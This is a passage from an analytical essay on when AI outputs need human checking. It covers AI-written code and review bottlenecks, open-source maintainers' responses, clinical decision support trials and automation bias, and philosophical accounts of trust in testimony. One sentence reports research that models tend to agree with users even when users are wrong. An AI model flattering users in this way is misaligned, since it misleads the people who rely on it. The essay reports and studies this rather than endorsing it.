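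Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has more alarming figures. Osmani reports that it tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI, and that incidents per pull request more than tripled. Incidents reflect harm to users more directly than reverts do. But Osmani warns that Faros has a commercial interest in the problem. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes. The two findings may be compatible, since a team can have more incidents and fix them without reverting any code.

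### How much of the new code is released

Most users get merged code only when a project publishes a new version, called a release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the rise in coding reaches a release. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

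Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%. Only the commit figure includes agents that work on their own, as the paper gives no estimate of how those agents affect releases. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, which is still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

The table shows the separate effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, and of interactive agents such as Claude Code, which write and edit code alongside the programmer.

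| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, including review. Their argument relies on a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, so extra code does little to replace the human effort needed to use it. At an elasticity of zero, the two would be used in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

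The model is consistent with a review bottleneck but doesn't show that one exists. Human effort is the only other input at each stage, so any loss in the model has to come from people. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and chose its two parameters to fit only the autocomplete results.

The table allows a more direct test, because review begins only after someone opens a pull request. With autocomplete, pull requests rose by 11% and releases by 10%, so nearly all the shrinkage in the gain happened before a reviewer could have caused it. Some of that shrinkage may not be a loss, since AI tools tend to write longer code for the same job. With interactive agents, the gain fell from 65% for pull requests to 20% for releases, and review could explain part of that drop. But about two fifths of the shrinkage between commits and releases, measured on a logarithmic scale, happened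 before anyone opened a pull request.

Other work could also hold back releases, because teams have to decide what to build and test how the pieces work together. A count of releases may also understate how much new code reaches users, since a project that publishes a new version every month can put twice as many changes into each one. Finished software also needs users, and faster review wouldn't solve a lack of them. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four.

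The company with the doubling target gives another reason to treat review as only one possible explanation. Developers there who adopted AI produced 44% more in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The age of the code seems to matter, perhaps because assistants struggle with old systems. When careful review became too slow, the company let work bypass it, so review limits output only while a team requires it.

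### Time spent checking in METR's trials

Unlike these two studies, a trial by METR timed programmers as they checked an assistant's work, although the tools it tested are now nearly two years old. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

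In screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and correcting the AI's output, and another 4% waiting for it. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting. Without the checking and waiting, it would still take about 103 minutes. Checking therefore took substantial time, but the larger problem was that the assistant saved so little time elsewhere. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept.

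Lijo reanalysed the public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on which average one uses, and 34% without correcting for the AI-assisted tasks happening to be slightly harder. Each task was done only once, either with AI or without, so the data can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that it could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

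METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. By then, some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR thinks lower pay also discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI saves the most time. Some participants also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to record.

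The first trial is therefore good evidence about experienced programmers working on familiar code with the assistants of early 2025, but poor evidence about programmers today. METR itself thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

### When someone else has to review the code

Developers in METR's trials had good reason to check what the AI wrote, because their names were on it and they would have to maintain it. Open-source projects also accept changes from strangers. Someone who submits AI-written code may never contribute again, and the person who reviews it is often a volunteer.

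Rejected pull requests waste much more of the reviewer's time than the contributor's. Suppose a maintainer, who helps decide what goes into a project, needs 30 minutes to assess each pull request, and one in ten is worth merging. The maintainer then spends an average of five hours reviewing for each useful change. The contributors may have spent only a few minutes on each attempt, so they lose very little when a maintainer rejects one.

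*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes reviewing pull requests for DataFusion, a program for querying data that Lamb helps maintain. Some contributors opened more than ten pull requests in a day, so the project limited how many each contributor can have open. When Lamb comments on a change, the reply often arrives within minutes and looks like unedited AI text. Lamb could give the same comments to an AI assistant directly, so a contributor who only passes them on adds work without adding value.

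Maintainers used to accept the burden of reviewing code partly because they were training their successors. Godot (2026), which makes a free game engine, explains that reviewers find the work tedious but worthwhile when it teaches someone who may later become a maintainer. Reviewers lose that reward if their feedback only goes to a machine. The project announced that it would ban AI-written code beyond minor help such as code completion. It also planned to stop people with three or fewer merged pull requests from proposing new features without permission. But Godot acknowledges that it was short of reviewers before AI arrived and had managed to ignore the problem.

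Other projects have restricted contributions in different ways:

- Ghostty, a terminal program, requires outside AI-assisted changes to address a problem that the maintainers have already accepted. It adopted this rule in January 2026 after bad pull requests had risen at least tenfold, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. Since February, newcomers have also had to introduce themselves in their own words before submitting code.
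- The drawing tool tldraw and the AI project Flue refuse all outside pull requests. Their maintainers prefer to run their own agents, as MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports.
- The data-transfer tool curl ended its programme of paying people who report security flaws, according to Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*. GitHub has also begun letting projects accept pull requests only from people they have added as collaborators.

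In November 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that ban AI-generated contributions. That is a small number, and projects with the worst problems are probably the most likely to publish a ban. RedMonk, an analyst firm, describes the vast majority of open-source projects as undecided. Maintainers sometimes add to the problem. The founder of tldraw had AI write task descriptions, and contributors gave these to their own assistants, which wrote code based on the first AI's mistakes.

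Some maintainers now welcome AI contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, involve AI. Early AI fixes were often wrong, but over the past year they have mostly been roughly right, and users who once only reported bugs can now send fixes. Lamb describes a daily flood of submissions and de Icaza doesn't, which may explain part of the difference between their accounts. A better assistant doesn't help a reviewer much if it attracts several times as many submissions, since someone still has to read the good ones.

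Restricting who may contribute reduces the volume of contributions, but it replaces some checking with trust in people. Chiang points out that the attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm published malicious code from accounts the projects already trusted.

### Shipping code that nobody has read

A few programmers have drawn a different conclusion and largely stopped reading code. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen runs 20 to 30 agents at once and spends the time on detailed plans, which the agents follow for hours. Chen built an automatic gate, No Mistakes, that checks the code before it is merged, and Chen steps in when an agent gets stuck.

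Companies are moving in the same direction, though not always deliberately. About a third of the pull requests at the company with the doubling target had no human reviewer by April 2026. The people who submitted them may have read the code first, but the records don't show whether they did. In the Faros data, merges without any review rose by 31%, which Osmani attributes to reviewers who couldn't keep up. Some open-source projects keep a person for the final step. In what MacManus calls a software factory, agents sort incoming requests, reproduce the bug, write a fix and review it, and then a human merges the result. Requiring a person to approve each merge doesn't ensure that they read the code, and whether they do makes a large difference.

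People miss many errors when they review code, especially rare ones late in a long session, so a tired reviewer's approval adds less protection than a rule requiring human review implies. This strengthens the case for dropping the rule. Osmani thinks there is now too much code for a person to read every line, and would reserve people's attention for the changes that could do the most harm.

The main objection concerns the second purpose of review. If one agent writes the code and other agents review it, everyone may feel confident even though, as Osmani puts it, "nobody actually understood anything". A programmer who writes code by hand has to work out why it should be written that way and can explain this to a reviewer. An agent's reasoning is usually lost once the code is finished, so the first person who needs to understand the code has to reconstruct that reasoning, possibly during an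 emergency.

Chen's plans answer part of this objection, because they record what the software should do and why a person wanted it. They don't show how the code does it, or what it does in situations the plans don't cover. Osmani suggests having agents write down what they tried and ruled out, and attaching these notes to each pull request. Accurate notes would make the code easier to understand later. Someone who has never seen the code will find it hard to check an agent's explanation of it when something breaks. Because that explanation is also an output that needs checking, this weakens the possible reply that nobody needs to understand the code in advance.

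How much this matters depends on who uses the software and how long it lasts. Chen has no team to keep informed and no old system to maintain, so Osmani thinks most readers shouldn't copy the method. Osmani gives no figures for how often Chen's code fails, so the example shows that one skilled person can work this way, but not how well it works. For larger teams, the harm from lost understanding is still mostly a prediction. A company could measure it by comparing how long its engineers take to fix faults in code that a colleague reviewed with how long they take in code that nobody read.

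## Evidence from clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Doctors and nurses were checking its recommendations long before AI assistants could write code.

### Checkability as a legal test

Software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, which puts it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress made an exception for decision support that meets four conditions:

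- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, and not to rely primarily on them.

The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) sets out what the agency expects under the fourth condition. The maker should describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how developers built and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out any that are missing. In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatment options for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in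 a practice guideline, so a specialist can compare the two directly.

A risk score from a statistical model is harder to review. A doctor can learn roughly how often the score is wrong from a description of the training data and test results, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device, while a warning about a known drug interaction can qualify for the exception. This reasoning is consistent with the search model described earlier, in which a doctor with one minute to look will find only 18% of errors if finding one takes five minutes on average.

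The boundary is vague, though. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has never defined "time critical". *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, gives a response within 24 hours as an example of an immediate one. Cooley also criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That is thin support, but later experiments back up the general concern, including the one in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

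Those radiologists also illustrate a gap in the legal test. Doctors who have enough time to review a recommendation may not do so, but the fourth condition concerns only what the maker intends the software to make possible. A product can therefore meet it even if most doctors accept its recommendations unread.

When software fails the test, the law partly replaces the clinician's check of each recommendation with the regulator's check of the product. The regulator's check often involves little evidence about patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The others may have passed tests of accuracy, but accuracy on stored cases doesn't show what happens when a busy clinician uses the device.

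The January guidance doesn't discuss how the conditions apply to generative AI. The FDA published a discussion paper on that subject in August 2026, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's paper proposes grading a product's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy, tools for patients might get a higher risk rating because patients can't check the output, and an instruction would still be an instruction if "talk to your doctor" were added. The proposed tests would also cover automation bias, so they would begin to measure whether people do review the advice as well as whether they can.

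*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety of generative AI medical devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is true of error rates, which a doctor who sees one patient at a time can't measure, but the developer isn't present when the software makes an error about a particular patient.

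### How many alerts per true case

Alerts are the oldest common form of decision support, and clinicians dismiss most of them. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Like the approval rate for Claude Code's requests, the override rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention, so someone has to review individual overrides. Karen Nanji and colleagues did so for outpatient prescribing in 2014 and judged 53% of the overrides appropriate.

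The number of alerts a clinician must examine to find one true case depends on how common the condition is. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients who have it, $h$ the share of those patients that the software flags, and $a$ the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{alerts per true case} = \frac{\pi h + (1-\pi)\,a}{\pi h}.$$

The best-known example is a sepsis model that Epic, a maker of electronic health records, supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. About 6.6% of the patients developed sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 33% of those patients and 17% of the others.

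Out of 1,000 patients, about 66 would develop sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, along with 159 patients who never developed it, and would miss the other 44 cases. A clinician would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If sepsis were a third as common and the model equally accurate, the clinician would have to examine about 24.

The figure of eight patients examined per sepsis case overstates the model's usefulness, because clinicians had already recognised most of the cases it detected. Of the 6,971 patients the model flagged, only 183 had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time. A clinician would therefore have examined about 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

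A 2024 study of the same model by Fahad Kamran and colleagues suggests why it added so little. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Guessing would achieve 50%. The model achieved 87% with scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order a blood culture, which tests for infection, when they already suspect one. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from data that reflected the doctors' own suspicions. Such an alert is a poor independent check because it tends not to fire in the cases that doctors have also missed.

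A sepsis system called TREWS has done better. In 2022 Katharine Henry and colleagues reported that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Roy Adams and colleagues found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose TREWS alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards or to clearer cases, so the alert may not account for the whole difference. But the comparison with Epic's model suggests that clinicians will examine alerts when a reasonable share of them are right.

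### Doctors with a language model

Unlike an alert, which concerns one condition, a language model can comment on the whole case. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored how well the physicians listed possible diagnoses, gave evidence for and against them, and chose the next steps.

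In one trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, as Sánchez reports, and the trial's estimated difference between it and the physicians without it was 16 percentage points. Access to the model didn't save a significant amount of time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) reports 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without.

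The trial didn't ask the doctors to check GPT-4's answers, so its results don't show that checking is useless or that the doctors only hindered the model. They could consult GPT-4 however they liked, and someone who asks it one narrow question never sees the full answer that scored 92%. The researchers got those full answers by giving the model each complete case with a carefully written prompt. The case descriptions also already contained the relevant facts, which a doctor in a clinic would have had to collect. And the scoring rewarded full written explanations, which a language model produces more readily than a doctor who is short of time.

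The average score also says little about errors. A check can remove serious mistakes and still lower the average, if the checker also spoils enough correct answers. Suppose a model is wrong in a share $q$ of cases, and a doctor corrects a share $s$ of its wrong answers but replaces a share $u$ of its right ones with wrong ones. The doctor improves on the model alone only if

$$q\,s > (1-q)\,u.$$

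If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the doctor corrects half its errors, the doctor's review lowers overall accuracy when it also changes more than 5.6% of the model's correct answers to wrong ones. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and the doctor still corrects half its errors, that limit falls to 1%. So as models improve, doctors have to become more selective about overruling them.

Doctors don't seem to be that selective yet. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. It also describes a well-documented tendency to override algorithmic advice, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The condition above gives all mistakes equal weight, though. A doctor who introduces several harmless errors but prevents one fatal prescription may help patients even though accuracy falls.

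Access to a model has helped in other trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Training physicians to use AI may matter more than giving them access to it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians who had taken a course on using AI. Those with access to a model scored about 71%, and those without it scored 43%. The two trials on diagnosis differ in participants and cases as well as training, so comparing them can't show how much of the larger gain in this trial came from the course.

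### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether trained physicians catch a model's mistakes. The 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

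Physicians given unaltered advice chose the right leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given altered advice. These figures are averages over all six cases, but only three cases had altered advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, accuracy on the altered cases must have fallen by about 29 points, to roughly 62%.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the model. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger. Participants had more than 12 minutes per case and could look things up elsewhere. The FDA's guidance assumes that a professional can review the advice in this situation, but the training didn't prevent the harm.

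The trial had no group that worked without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. But in an earlier experiment with 223 health professionals, which Liu and colleagues cite, wrong advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, whose conditions were hard to diagnose. A diagnostic assistant listened to every consultation and produced suggestions, but the doctors saw them in only 140 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, the software stored the suggestions without showing them. The researchers could therefore compare how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant when they saw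 its suggestions and when they didn't.

At the end, each doctor listed up to three possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without, after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. Consultations took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the assistant.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of the 51 cases where they could see it and in 19 of the 47 where they couldn't. The difference suggests that doctors relied too much on the assistant, but it isn't statistically significant (P = 0.09).

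Readers can also use the published counts to calculate how often the doctors' first diagnosis was right, assuming that two correct diagnoses always count as a match.

| Doctor's first diagnosis | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right, when the assistant was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Right, when the assistant was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Same mistake as the assistant | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

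Correct suggestions helped by about as many percentage points as wrong ones hurt, so the assistant was useful mainly because it was right more often than wrong. The doctors were poor at catching its errors, reaching the right first diagnosis in only 6 of the 51 consultations in which they saw a wrong suggestion.

Doctors who weren't shown the assistant's suggestions still repeated 40% of its mistakes, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. In their 120 consultations, the doctor was wrong in 59 and the assistant in 47. Both were wrong in 33, compared with about 23 if their errors had been independent. So even without automation bias, a doctor isn't a fully independent check on a diagnostic assistant.

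The numbers are small, the cases were deliberately difficult, and the assistant ran on models from 2024. At least one of the study's authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Doctors in both groups could not use their usual reference sources, which probably made the assistant look more helpful than it would be in a real clinic.

Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant helped a great deal on the hardest cases and did slight harm on the easiest. But they measured a case's difficulty by how often doctors who couldn't see the assistant's suggestions got it wrong. A case those doctors got wrong through bad luck would count as hard, and the doctors who could see suggestions would then seem to do much better on it. This method probably produced some of the pattern.

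### Drafted replies to patients

Patients send their doctors many messages through hospital websites, and some record systems now offer an AI draft of each reply. The doctor can send the draft, edit it or start again. This looks like a good use for an assistant because the messages are short and the doctor knows the subject.

The early studies found that AI-drafted replies saved little or no time. In 2024 Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues reported that physicians at the University of California San Diego spent 21.8% longer reading messages when drafts were available. Their replies became 17.9% longer, and the time they took to reply didn't change. At Stanford, Patricia Garcia and colleagues found that clinicians used only about 20% of the drafts, and the time they spent didn't change either. The clinicians did report feeling less burdened and exhausted, which is a benefit even without a saving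 in time.

A doctor who already knows the answer can write a two-sentence reply faster than she can check a two-paragraph draft. The unaided time $H$ is so short that checking can easily take up all the time the draft saves. Drafts should help more when a reply needs a long explanation that the doctor can check at a glance.

Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four.

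Because planted errors made up 22% of those drafts, doctors may miss an even larger share in practice. On the other hand, the patients were imaginary, and a doctor who knows a patient might notice that a draft mentions the wrong drug. In a 2024 study by Shan Chen and colleagues, oncologists assessed GPT-4's replies to simulated questions from cancer patients. In 7.1% of the assessments, they judged that sending the reply unedited would risk severe harm. Current models are probably much safer, but the errors a doctor misses reach patients, who are poorly placed to recognise them.

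### The model as the checker

In all these arrangements, the software makes a suggestion and a person checks it. The clinician can also decide first and then have the model check for mistakes.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried a tool called AI Consult, which Robert Korom and colleagues described in 2025. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o at key points in the visit. The model returns a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern that the clinician may ignore, and red for a serious one that the clinician must read before going on. The clinician still makes the final decision.

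Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The improvement came only after Penda had coached its staff and encouraged them to respond to the red signals.

This study is stronger evidence than a simulation, because the patients were real and the clinicians were doing their ordinary work. But the raters judged written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could make their care look better than it was. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered didn't differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study.

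Reversing the order changes what a check costs. The clinician does the whole job by hand, so the tool can't save time on that visit. Instead, it adds the time needed to read and consider its objections:

$$\text{time per visit} = H + b\,r,$$

where $b$ is the number of objections per visit and $r$ is the time each one takes. For example, suppose the model objects in 20% of visits and an objection takes a minute. The tool then adds 12 seconds to the average visit. If it also prevents an error in 4% of visits, it uses five minutes of a clinician's time for each error prevented. That is a bargain for most medical errors. In Lijo's terms, the time saving $\tau$ is slightly negative, and the tool has to earn its place by making $\delta$, the change in the share of faulty outputs, negative too.

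An objection is also a kind of alert, and the same arithmetic applies. If most objections are wrong, clinicians will learn to dismiss them. The hidden suggestions in the Madrid study give a rough idea of how a model would do in this role. Suppose the assistant had objected whenever its main suggestion differed from the doctor's first diagnosis. In the 120 consultations, it would have objected 54 times:

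| Doctor's first diagnosis | What the assistant would have done | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 47 |
| Right | Objected wrongly | 14 |
| Wrong | Objected and suggested the right diagnosis | 26 |
| Wrong | Objected but suggested another wrong diagnosis | 14 |
| Wrong | Agreed with the mistake | 19 |

A doctor would have had to consider about two objections for each one that offered the right answer, far fewer than the eight alerts per sepsis case. But in about a third of the consultations where the doctor was wrong, the assistant would have agreed with the mistake and perhaps made the doctor more confident in it. The cases were unusually hard, so useful objections and shared mistakes would both be rarer in an ordinary clinic.

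The reversed order makes the clinician's judgment more independent. A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the model's can't have copied it, so a disagreement between them is informative. The doctor also keeps practicing diagnosis, and the clinic can carry on if the software fails. However, a doctor who expects the model to catch mistakes may take less care over the first decision, just as one nurse may rely on another in a double check.

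The model's check on the clinician is less independent, because it relies on notes that the clinician wrote. If the clinician never asked about recent travel, the model can't detect that the patient has been somewhere with malaria, though it can flag the missing question. The notes also include the clinician's diagnosis, which may bias the model toward agreement. A better design would have the model produce a diagnosis from the symptoms and test results before it receives the clinician's, just as a pharmacist and a nurse should each calculate a dose separately.

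Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) tested a similar design in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%.

Deciding before seeing the model's advice made no statistically significant difference compared with seeing the advice first. The model alone scored 90% in that trial, and a person loses little by deferring to advice that accurate. Deciding first should help when the model is wrong, but a trial would need many more of those cases to measure the benefit.

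## What can justify accepting an output unchecked

People often accept one another's work without checking it. A patient takes the tablets a doctor prescribes, and a driver pays for a new carburettor without looking under the bonnet. Philosophers have asked what makes this reasonable, and their answers help show when someone can rely on an AI assistant in the same way.

### Relying on people who know more

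In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) writes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could investigate some of these beliefs but not all. He doubts, for example, that he could ever follow the mathematics of relativity.

Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. She may be unable to assess or even understand the expert's reasons, but she needs grounds for thinking that the expert has done the necessary work. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Similarly, doctors who too often overrule a model that is more accurate than they are make less reliable judgments.

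Hardwig holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only that the expert is competent, not that the expert's claim is true. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues instead that a good reason to trust the expert is also evidence for the claim. The disagreement affects what a person who accepts an unchecked output knows. The paper's view seems right when the reason is a track record. If 98 of an assistant's last 100 summaries were accurate and nothing sets the next one apart, the user has evidence that the next one is accurate too, even without reading the source.

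Hardwig's account assumes that the expert has reasons, and an assistant may not have any. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models have no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people still treat the models' factual claims as testimony, not as readings from a thermometer. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, avoid the dispute by holding that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding them, provided it tracks the truth reliably.

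To decide whether to check an assistant's output, a user needs only evidence that its outputs on that kind of task are usually right. Similarly, it makes sense to rely on a thermometer that has agreed with other thermometers in the past, even though it has no reasons for its readings.

### Default trust or independent grounds

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence a listener needs before believing a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main positions. Reductionists, in the tradition of David Hume, think the listener needs positive reasons, not ultimately based on more testimony, to consider the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists, in the tradition of Thomas Reid, think the listener may believe what the speaker says unless there is a reason for doubt.

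Default trust explains why a tourist can reasonably follow a stranger's directions to a hotel. It is a less convincing reason to believe an anonymous blogger, or a notebook dropped by aliens and written in what looks like English. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but no reason to believe it either.

A reductionist would want evidence that this assistant is reliable on this kind of task, since a friend who is reliable about music may be unreliable about politics. The vendor's assurance isn't enough on its own, because it is also testimony.

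A non-reductionist would let the user begin by trusting the assistant, but that trust wouldn't last long, because the user soon learns that assistants make mistakes. The vendor's own terms may warn about them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of someone who sits in a parked car with her eyes closed while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. She can reasonably believe the descriptions until she opens her eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A lawyer who finds out that an assistant supplied a citation without searching any database is in a similar position. So on either view, the user soon needs evidence that the assistant is reliable.

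Reid's case for default trust also applies better to people than to assistants. He thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to believe a speaker. Developers train assistants partly on which answers people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* cites research showing that models tend to agree with users even when users are wrong.

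A human witness usually also has a reputation to protect. A surveyor who invents a measurement could lose clients or a licence, which is a good reason to admit to not knowing. An assistant has no career to lose. Its maker has a reputation, and therefore a reason to reduce errors overall, but one wrong figure in one analyst's brief does the maker almost no harm.

### How a novice can judge an expert

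Plato asked whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman considers a modern version, in which a layperson must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson can look for: arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track record. Someone with a single assistant can look for the same kinds of evidence, though they are deciding whether to rely on it at all.

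A layperson often can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because they depend on facts that only experts can assess. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other can't, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. He considers quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too. A language model's smoothness is no evidence of expertise, because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Its ability to answer objections is also weaker evidence than a person's, since it can produce a plausible rebuttal to almost anything. The user can still look up the facts that the argument relies on, but then she is checking the output.

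Agreement from other experts helps justify accepting an output only if they would be less likely to agree when the first expert is wrong, which may not be true of a second copy of the same model.

Credentials show that established experts have tested someone. They work well for people partly because a person who passes a medical exam almost always has many ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't test. It is much less safe to infer untested abilities when a model passes. Maintainers would often have rejected the AI-written code changes that passed the tests, which shows that a good score can leave out much of what users care about.

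Goldman illustrates why interests matter with a study of research on cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The company that sells an AI assistant has an interest in reporting a low error rate, even though the assistant itself earns no fee for recommending a drug and may in that respect look better than a human expert. Users who believe the company's figure too readily will check too little.

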